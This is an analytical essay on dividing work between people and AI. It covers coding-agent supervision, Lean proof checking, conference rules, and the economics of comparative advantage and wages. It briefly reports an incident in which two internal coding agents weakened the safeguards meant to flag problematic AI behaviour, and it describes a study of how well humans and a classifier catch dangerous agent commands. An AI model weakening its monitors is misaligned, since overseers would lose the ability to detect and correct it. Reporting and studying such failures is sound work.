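Chess could lead us to underestimate or overestimate what people can add to machines in open-ended work. Both players see the whole board, the rules never change and the result is clear within hours, so a person rarely knows anything relevant that the engine doesn't. In open-ended work, a manager deciding whether to fund a project may know that its founder is about to quit. But chess engines improved over decades, which gave people time to find new ways to help, and the forecasting gap closed much faster. Tournament forecasting is also fairly closed, because somebody has already chosen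 the question and defined what counts as a yes. De Neufville thinks the harder problem may be how to use accurate forecasts, since decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change it.

People kept playing chess after their input no longer improved the best moves. Top players compete without engines but train with them, and an essay in Persuasion argues that they play far better as a result. Organizers can ban computers from games because players and spectators want a contest between people, whereas someone who pays for a forecast usually just wants it to be right.

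## People supervising AI agents in software and mathematics

The role of programmers has changed much as that of freestyle chess players did. Programmers used to write code themselves, and then they began accepting or rejecting an AI model's suggestions for the next few lines. Now they can give a whole task to an agent that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself, and then review the result. Briefly's *Building an AI native engineering team* relates the change to how long a model can keep working. A few years ago, models could reason for about 30 seconds, enough for a small suggestion. By August 2025, according to METR, leading models could complete 2 hours and 17 minutes of work with about a 50% chance of a correct result, and they have improved a great deal since.

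The most detailed figures on how people supervise these agents come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies are reporting on their own products and benefit if customers trust agents with more work.

### How much agents finish alone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they assigned. The figures overstate the agents' progress if the researchers learned to hand over only suitable tasks, and understate it if they became more ambitious.

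Success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. The monitoring result is useful for function allocation because people are bad at keeping watch for long periods.

Tunguz (2026), an investor, reports that the typical OpenAI researcher ran four agents in parallel in August. By the span-of-supervision formula, a fully occupied researcher could supervise four agents if each worked alone for three times as long as it then needed attention. OpenAI's research staff logged 3.14 agent-workdays for every eight-hour human shift. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output per human day. That description is accurate only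 if the agents' results are as good as a person's, and Tunguz suggests that much of the gain may come from machines working around the clock.

Supervisors can also lose the tools they rely on to monitor agents. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report in October, two of the company's internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

### Approving commands one at a time

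Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran a command or changed a file, which is level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. These requests led to inattention among users, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue".

Many experienced users chose to give the agent more autonomy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at over 40 percent for people with at least 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with only about 10 sessions. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, which is closer to supervisory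 control.

Users who still received permission requests approved 97 percent of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show careless reviewing. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it would measure. During each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6 percent). An automatic check by an AI classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

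The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the automatic check missed. That is about 5 percent, which corresponds to h, the share of errors that a person corrects, in the checker arithmetic for doctors. Requiring human approval as well as the automatic check would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The testers caught nearly 15 percent of the commands that the check also blocked, so the ones it missed were probably harder for people too.

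Developers would probably catch more in their own projects, where they know the files and any damage would affect them. Anthropic also didn't report how many safe commands the testers or the check blocked. Without these false-alarm rates, nobody can tell how much of the check's advantage came from distinguishing harmful commands from safe ones better and how much came from blocking more readily.

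The testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This drop looks like Mackworth's vigilance decrement, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. An AI model classified 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, and they may have chosen differently for risky projects.

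In August 2026, Anthropic made the automatic check the default on several of its plans. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. This is an example of the leftover principle, because the user gets the cases that the automatic system couldn't resolve. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

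### Planning and knowing the subject

Users are much more critical of plans than of commands, and they reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. They may reject a good plan just because they want something different. When checking plans, users have an advantage that Bainbridge's impossible checking task leaves out, because they know what they want and the agent has to find out.

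Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and attribute each decision to the user or the agent. Users made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The model also rated how well users understood the task. In a typical session, the agent took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert.

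Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users rated intermediate or higher. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19 percent of the sessions that ran into trouble, and other users did so in 5 to 7 percent. The ratings may exaggerate the value of expertise because they were based partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, which also depends on how the session went.

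Being a programmer mattered less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 34 percent of sessions that produced code, compared with 29 percent for people in other occupations. An accountant who knows exactly which rules a script must enforce can count as an expert without ever having used the programming language.

These results measure whether a session succeeds, and a new programmer may learn nothing from a successful one, which is the danger Friedrichsen saw for the next generation of checkers. But knowledge of a field such as accounting or biology seems to account for much of the difference in success, and people can learn that without writing code. Intermediates did nearly as well as experts, so if agents interfere with learning, most of the harm would come from keeping newcomers below the intermediate level.

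### What a proof checker confirms

A programmer reviewing an agent's code usually has to read and test it. Mathematicians can leave much more of the checking to a program called a proof assistant. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes Lean, the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, as a response to a "trust bottleneck", since no mathematician can personally verify every result.

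A person or an AI model using Lean first writes the theorem and any definitions it needs in Lean's language, then writes the proof. Lean breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic and results it has already checked. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, adds in the talk *Lean* that users can export proofs and have other programs check them.

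Checking proofs in Lean largely avoids Bainbridge's problem, because the checker doesn't have to be as capable as whoever found the proof. But Lean's kernel has had at least one bug that affected its soundness, meaning its guarantee that false statements have no accepted proofs. The person or model writing a proof can also leave a gap by typing "sorry", which tells Lean to accept a claim without proof for now. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that a single gap lets Lean accept everything built on it. Anyone can search for these gaps without understanding the mathematics.

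Somebody also has to run the check, which can take a lot of computing power. In September 2026, Claude formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, rewriting it as 13 million lines that Lean could check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, describes how the mathematician whom Anthropic asked to examine the proof ran out of computer memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof passed.

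### Whether the statement says what was meant

Lean cannot check whether the formal theorem is the one its author had in mind. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that seems correct at first glance but is false. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. The statement fails because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

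Nobody could prove this version, so someone would eventually notice the mistake. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous because it can be proved. If someone fixed the problem with zeros but accidentally restricted n to multiples of 4, Lean would accept a proof of a case known since the seventeenth century.

Reading a formal statement can take a lot of work. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard mathematical library. The company Axiom has used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. About 5,600 lines of the code contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional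 cases in the list.

Xena considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly. A proof is good evidence against some errors. If the definitions left a group out, the classification would be false and have no proof. But if a definition were too broad and let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still provable.

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an AI model, about 45 percent of them with some Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never said it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra from 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture. OpenAI later retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three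 had Lean code.

In December, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers also include the stronger claim that there are infinitely many such spaces, which the Lean proof doesn't cover.

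Authors are well placed to check the statements of their own theorems. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI and Lean to verify research papers and gives instructions for any mathematician who subscribes to a leading model. The work is harder to divide between people and AI when a model writes a large library that no person has read. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists support a large, coordinated effort but warn that formalizing everything as quickly as possible could do lasting damage. One danger is that later theorems will rely on definitions that no person has checked.

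### Proofs about software

Software developers face the same problem with specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in work with the company Theorem.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic automatically converted existing fuzz tests into specifications instead of writing new ones by hand. Fuzz tests feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input up to a set size, whereas a fuzz test can try only some inputs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, and Claude found hundreds of bugs during the work.

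EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes proofs that programs finish normally, without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs apply only to 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a model of one type of processor running Linux. They rule out many security holes, but a program that finished normally and returned the wrong answer could still pass.

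Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to specifying and modeling the software. Their employer sells such services, but other developers report the same shift. When the company Succinct formalized one of its own cryptographic systems, Claude wrote proofs with little human involvement, because Lean rejected the wrong ones. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* says that writing the definitions everyone would have to trust was harder. The exercise also revealed that the company, in 30 pages of mathematics, had mistakenly claimed a stronger privacy property than its system had.

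### Tasks that lasted and tasks that didn't

The job of guiding a machine through a proof did not last long. When Claude Code was new, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that it could complete many complex steps but still needed a human "project manager". By September 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude had worked largely autonomously for 11 days and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. SiliconANGLE adds that people gave it limited high-level input, and that its first attempt failed and it succeeded only after Anthropic gave it a tool for planning long proofs.

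In 2024, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, started a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians expected to take several years. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he congratulated Anthropic and noted that Claude had followed a proof from 1995, while he was formalizing a more modern one. His project can still produce something new, but it will not be the first to formalize the theorem.

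Formalizing mathematics also takes far less time than it used to. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites an old rule of thumb that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook took 40 hours. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, formalizing OpenAI's 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow would have taken 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified it in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the comparison is between hours of human labor and elapsed hours, but the difference would be enormous even if the estimate were far off.

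Anthropic's study of coding sessions found that the share devoted mainly to fixing broken code fell from 33 to 19 percent in seven months. Agents may have been writing fewer bugs, or fixing them in the course of other work. Over the same period, software professionals' five-point advantage over other users stayed the same, although both groups became more successful.

People have kept deciding what to build and checking what formal statements mean for longer than they have kept other tasks. Both depend on what somebody wants, so AI doesn't automatically take them over by getting better at proving or programming. But people may still do less of this work. The fuzz tests supplied specifications that people had written for another purpose, and AI wrote the definitions behind Axiom's theorem about finite groups.

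### Reserving understanding for people

An institution can also assign a task to people by rule. For its 2027 meeting, the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, allows everyone to use AI but requires all authors to be human and to take responsibility for the work. Each author may submit at most five papers. The program committee explained that AI makes it much easier to write papers on important open problems without understanding them.

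STOC also requires every paper to have a recorded talk of 20 to 30 minutes, given by a human author who is visible in the recording. The talk must reflect the authors' own understanding, and they may use AI to prepare the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

None of the usual rules for function allocation would give people the task of explaining the proof, since an AI model might do it better, more cheaply, and with no engineering obstacle. The STOC committee gives it to people because the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another, and it gains little from speakers who can't answer basic questions about their papers. The explanation is valuable partly because the person giving it has had to understand the result.

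A recorded talk is an imperfect test of that understanding, because an author could rehearse an explanation written by AI and viewers can't ask questions. Live questioning would be harder to fake but would take much more organizing. Watching the recorded talks is manageable. STOC's public list has 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the previous two years. At 25 minutes each, the videos would last about 694 hours, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members if one member watched each video.

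The committee describes its rules as experiments. The organizers of FOCS, another major conference in the field, are still deciding what to do. In *FOCS community survey* (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio), open until January 4, 2027, they ask researchers which of the conference's traditional goals should remain priorities. These goals include selecting the best papers, spreading understanding and introducing young researchers to the field.

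## Comparative advantage when the machine is better at everything

STOC's organizers needed a rule to keep the job of explaining proofs for people. In a 1960 essay, Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave a reason why some work might stay with people without a rule, even if machines did all of it better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the essay at length. Simon predicted that within 25 years engineers would be able to build machines for "any and all human functions in organizations", but added that this "says nothing of how we shall use them".

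Simon expected comparative advantage to determine how work is divided between people and computers. Suppose computers are 1,000 times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. An hour of computer time replaces 1,000 hours of bookkeeping or 100 hours of dictation. An organization with limited computer time should use it for bookkeeping and employ more stenographers. Similarly, if computers were 100 times faster than executives at investment decisions and ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the executives would handle grievances.

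Simon's deadline passed in 1985 without such machines, but his argument doesn't depend on the date. It also doesn't require any task that only people can do, which later writers sometimes forget. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, citing a 1965 book by Simon, begins by explaining that people and machines can both be fully employed whatever their relative productivity, but ends by giving people the tasks "which can only be done by people". That is a claim about absolute advantage, and it fails once there are no such tasks.

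### How the human role can reverse

Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 judgments (decisions on disputed insurance claims, for example) or process 1,000 routine forms, while a person can make one judgment or process two forms. The machine gives up ten forms for each judgment it makes and the person gives up only two, so the person should make judgments.

Having the person make judgments produces a small gain. If an office needs ten judgments in an hour, the machine can make them all in six minutes and process 900 forms in the remaining time. If the person makes one of the ten, the machine has time for 910 forms. If the person processes forms instead, the total is 902.

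Now suppose engineers make the machine ten times faster at judgments and no faster at forms. In the time each needs to make one judgment, the machine can complete one form and the person can complete two. The person should switch to forms, because the office's total would then be 992, compared with 991 if the person kept making judgments. The person still has a comparative advantage, but it is now in the routine work previously assigned to the machine.

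So comparative advantage gives no general reason to expect that people will end up with the work that requires judgment. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* takes the more common view that AI will amplify people's advantage in judgment. In its example, a radiologist talks to patients and decides whether an abnormality needs treatment, because the computing power needed for that work could instead diagnose thousands of other scans. This is right only if thousands of scans are waiting, and only until AI improves faster at the conversations and decisions than at reading scans. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) is more cautious and calls one remaining human advantage, in situations whose possible outcomes nobody can list, "strictly provisional".

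### What the person's hour is worth

If the office can rent the machine for $5 an hour, a judgment by machine costs 5 cents and a form costs half a cent. The office has no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs for the same output. The person's hour is therefore worth 5 cents at first, the price of one judgment, and 1 cent after the machine improves, the price of two forms.

Working with a person also takes machine time, because the machine has to hand over the task and read the result. Before the improvement, the person's one judgment saved 36 seconds of machine time. The two forms now save only 7.2 seconds, so if coordination takes 10 seconds, the person is no longer worth employing.

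| What changes | Better use of the person's hour | Value of the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Judgments | 5 cents |
| Machine 10 times faster at judgments | Forms | 1 cent |
| Machine 10 times faster at both | Judgments | 0.5 cents |
| Machine 10 times faster at judgments, and its rent rises to $25 | Forms | 5 cents |
| Machine no faster, but its rent falls 13-fold | Judgments | About 0.4 cents |
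| Machine 10 times faster at judgments, and coordination takes 10 seconds | Neither | Less than nothing |

People who appeal to comparative advantage often treat three claims as one: that people will have some role, that the role will pay, and that it will be the role they have now. The table shows that these claims are separate. When the machine gets ten times faster at both jobs, the person keeps the same role but earns a tenth as much. When the machine's rent rises to $25, the person loses that role, though their pay stays the same. *Why I'm worried about job loss* makes a similar objection, that comparative advantage implies nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains.

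Even the claim that people will have some role holds only if coordination costs little and their work is good enough. Simon assumed that people and computers made decisions of equal quality. If a mistaken judgment costs the office $1 and the person makes 10 more mistakes per 100 judgments than the machine does, each judgment given to the person saves 5 cents but loses 10 cents through extra mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that people will remain valuable as "verifiers of last resort", but verifiers can also do more harm than good, as the arithmetic for doctors as checkers shows.

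### How fast the price is falling

The research group Epoch AI has measured the cost of reaching a given score with AI on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that this cost has been falling 13-fold a year. On one of the benchmarks, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science, a score of 75 percent cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 in mid-2026 (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). If a person could match that score while answering ten questions an hour, a machine could have answered an hour's worth of questions for $3 in January 2025 and for less than half a cent in mid-2026.

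How fast the cost of AI falls depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell about 3-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about 25-fold on another. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that Epoch AI did not measure the average price of AI. A company that always buys the newest model may not see its bills fall.

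An exam is also much simpler than a job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test in which six leading models tried the organization's own work and none met its standard for employees. If no machine can do a job adequately, the price of machine work doesn't cap what a person can earn doing it.

### Whether scarce computing protects wages

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) argues that people could stay well paid even if AI surpassed them at everything, because AI needs computing power and people don't. Suppose that in an hour a unit of computing can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. Replacing the human would take a fifth of a unit, which could produce $400 of engineering instead of $200 of medicine, so the human should keep seeing patients.

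This works as long as engineering is worth $2,000 a unit. As owners add computing, they will use up the most valuable engineering projects. Once the next project is worth less than $1,000 a unit, they will move some computing into medicine. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer and richer people would want more from AI, so the value of its best uses would rise without limit.

Wages, however, depend on the cost of replacing a person, which is the price of computing multiplied by the amount the job requires. In the insurance office, the machine's rent has to rise fivefold to cancel the effect of its improvement on the person's pay. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a fixed level of performance, which combines both factors, fell 13-fold a year, even though it reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. Scarcity has not kept this cost from falling sharply so far,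 but it might do so later if engineers run out of ways to make models more efficient.

A limited supply of computing also doesn't guarantee a high price. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) concludes that a fixed stock of computing earns a premium only while users want at least as much work as the machines can do. If the computers stand idle for part of the day, they can be used for medicine in that time without taking any computing away from engineering.

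Smith stresses that good jobs are possible and not guaranteed, and his main worry is energy. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but they needed stables and human care, and owners found better uses for the land and time. AI could similarly raise the price of energy until people could not afford food. A commenter in the forum debate *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes the point more generally, arguing that people have a comparative advantage "only in theory" if the resources that keep them alive could produce more AI labor instead. Smith thinks governments would probably step in, and he favors some limit on data centers so that they don't take too much land and energy.

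He also sees that roles could switch back and forth. AI might take over medicine for ten years, and the work might then return to people once there were better uses for the computing power, but by then the medical schools would have declined. People would be assigned, by comparative advantage, a job that hardly anyone had learned to do. This is Bainbridge's worry about the next generation of operators, applied to a whole profession.

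### Wages when machines can do all the work

Simon had his own answer to the comparison with horses. When demand for horses fell, their numbers soon followed, which need not happen with people. *An old result on automation and wages* (2019) explains the model in his 1965 book, which leads to the conclusion that better technology normally raises wages. If a unit of output sells for 1 and takes a units of labor and b units of capital to produce, then competition makes costs equal the price:

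w·a + (1 + r)·b = 1

where w is the wage and r the interest rate. Let a and b both be 0.5 and interest be 10 percent, so the wage is 0.90. If an invention cuts the capital requirement to 0.4 and interest stays the same, the wage rises to 1.12. Interest would have to exceed 37.5 percent before workers were worse off than at the start.

The model assumes that production needs labor. Suppose someone invents a fully automatic method that takes 0.8 units of capital and no labor. At 10 percent interest it costs 0.88 per unit, so investors compete for capital to build more of it, which pushes interest toward 25 percent. At that rate, firms that employ people can pay only 1.00, down from 1.12. In a comment on the 2019 post, the economist Ben Moll describes a project in which Simon's result fails in a related way, because it drops the assumption that savers will supply any amount of capital at the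 same interest rate.

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out what happens in the long run if artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do all valuable work and computing keeps growing. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and science as likely examples. He calls other work supplementary, perhaps including hospitality and the arts.

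The economy does better if AI also does the work people do than if AI and people specialize in different bottlenecks, as two trading countries might. With full specialization, AI's output would grow every year while people's stayed fixed, so the human bottlenecks would hold back the whole economy. Restrepo notes that having AI do both kinds of work is consistent with trade theory, in which a very large country may produce both goods and only the small one specializes.

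If all work is a bottleneck, output approaches

Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the amount of computing, H is the computing it would take to reproduce everything people do, and A is the output from one unit of computing. People add to output and receive A·H in total. The wage stops growing, because neither A nor H grows, and labor's share of income, H/(Q + H), heads toward zero as Q increases. If supplementary work stays with people, it pays even less than the computing needed to replace them, or firms would automate it.

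Restrepo's figures suggest that computing is still scarce in this sense. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all computers together equal 1,000 to 100,000 brains. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI reports for computing, it would match eight billion brains in about 12 to 17 years. The comparison is crude, since a program may need far more or far fewer operations than a brain to do the same job.

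Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. This is compatible with the insurance office, where the value of a person's hour falls from 5 cents to 1, because what the money buys also changes. At first, 5 cents buys one judgment or ten forms, and later, 1 cent buys two of either. The person can then buy fewer forms but more judgments, and never gets less than a person working alone could produce. Restrepo's proof similarly relies on the fact that people could always set up a zone without AGI and live as they did before, so the market has to offer them at least that much in total.

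The guarantee covers total wages, so some people can still lose badly. It also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A zone without AGI would have to outbid AI's owners for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the possible harm to workers is limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of both. But cheap judgments would do little for someone who earns 1 cent an hour and pays rent set by competition with data centers.

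Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. If automation is slow enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If machines can eventually do every task, wages collapse, and they may fall sooner if automation outpaces investment. Korinek and Suh also find that scarce resources nobody can reproduce could make the decline worse, while automating innovation could raise the returns to everyone.

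Wages can collapse in a way that is consistent with Restrepo's guarantee. In his model, people who can do the last bottleneck task that machines cannot do earn a scarcity premium, which they lose abruptly if a program masters the task while computing is plentiful. Their wages can fall a long way from a temporary peak. If computing is the limit instead, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other work.

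Wages can fall without anyone losing a job. In one scenario in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), AI matches the average person's competence and ability to coordinate. People with the right mix of skills still outperform it, and employment doesn't fall, but specialists' wages drop by 30 percent and coordinators' by 46 percent because their skills are no longer scarce. People will also refuse the job in which they have a comparative advantage if their best alternative, such as growing food or living on benefits, is worth more than the price of having the machine do it.

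### Work that people want from people

All these ceilings on pay assume that the customer accepts a machine's work as a substitute. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses an AI model to sort parts of jobs by whether people do them more effectively, whether laws or institutions require a person, and whether the work would lose its value if AI did it. Of these reasons to use a person, only the first disappears automatically as AI improves. The law that requires two pilots in an airliner stays in force until someone changes it, and chess spectators still want to watch people play.

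Restrepo doubts that most such preferences would survive a good enough machine. He imagines an AI therapist that emulates the best in the world, is available at any hour and never tires, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human. In his model, a large but finite amount of computing can make up for the absence of the human touch. That is plausible where patients want to get better. It doesn't fit a customer who wants a portrait because a particular person painted it, since no amount of computing can make that true of a machine's picture. No machine price limits the wage for such work, so pay could rise with customers' incomes.

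Smith expects people in a very rich society to pay $300 for a haircut, but comparative advantage alone does not imply this. If a machine cuts hair equally well for $2, a rich customer has no more reason to pay $300 than a poor one, unless the customer wants a human barber.

If total income grew tenfold and people spent 5 percent of it on work they specifically wanted from other people, that spending would equal half of the original total income. It could support many livelihoods, though popular performers might take most of it. People who earned only wages would also have less to spend than the owners of computing.

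Customers also have to know that a person did the work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that AI removes the scarcity premium from ordinary skilled work where buyers care mainly about speed, price and adequate quality, and that the effect is weaker where they will pay for human origin. Human origin is obvious in a live performance but not in a picture or an essay. Epoch AI found that American adults correctly identified images from AI models released since 2025 54 percent of the time, close to chance. An illustrator who wants to charge extra for working by hand would need a way to prove it.
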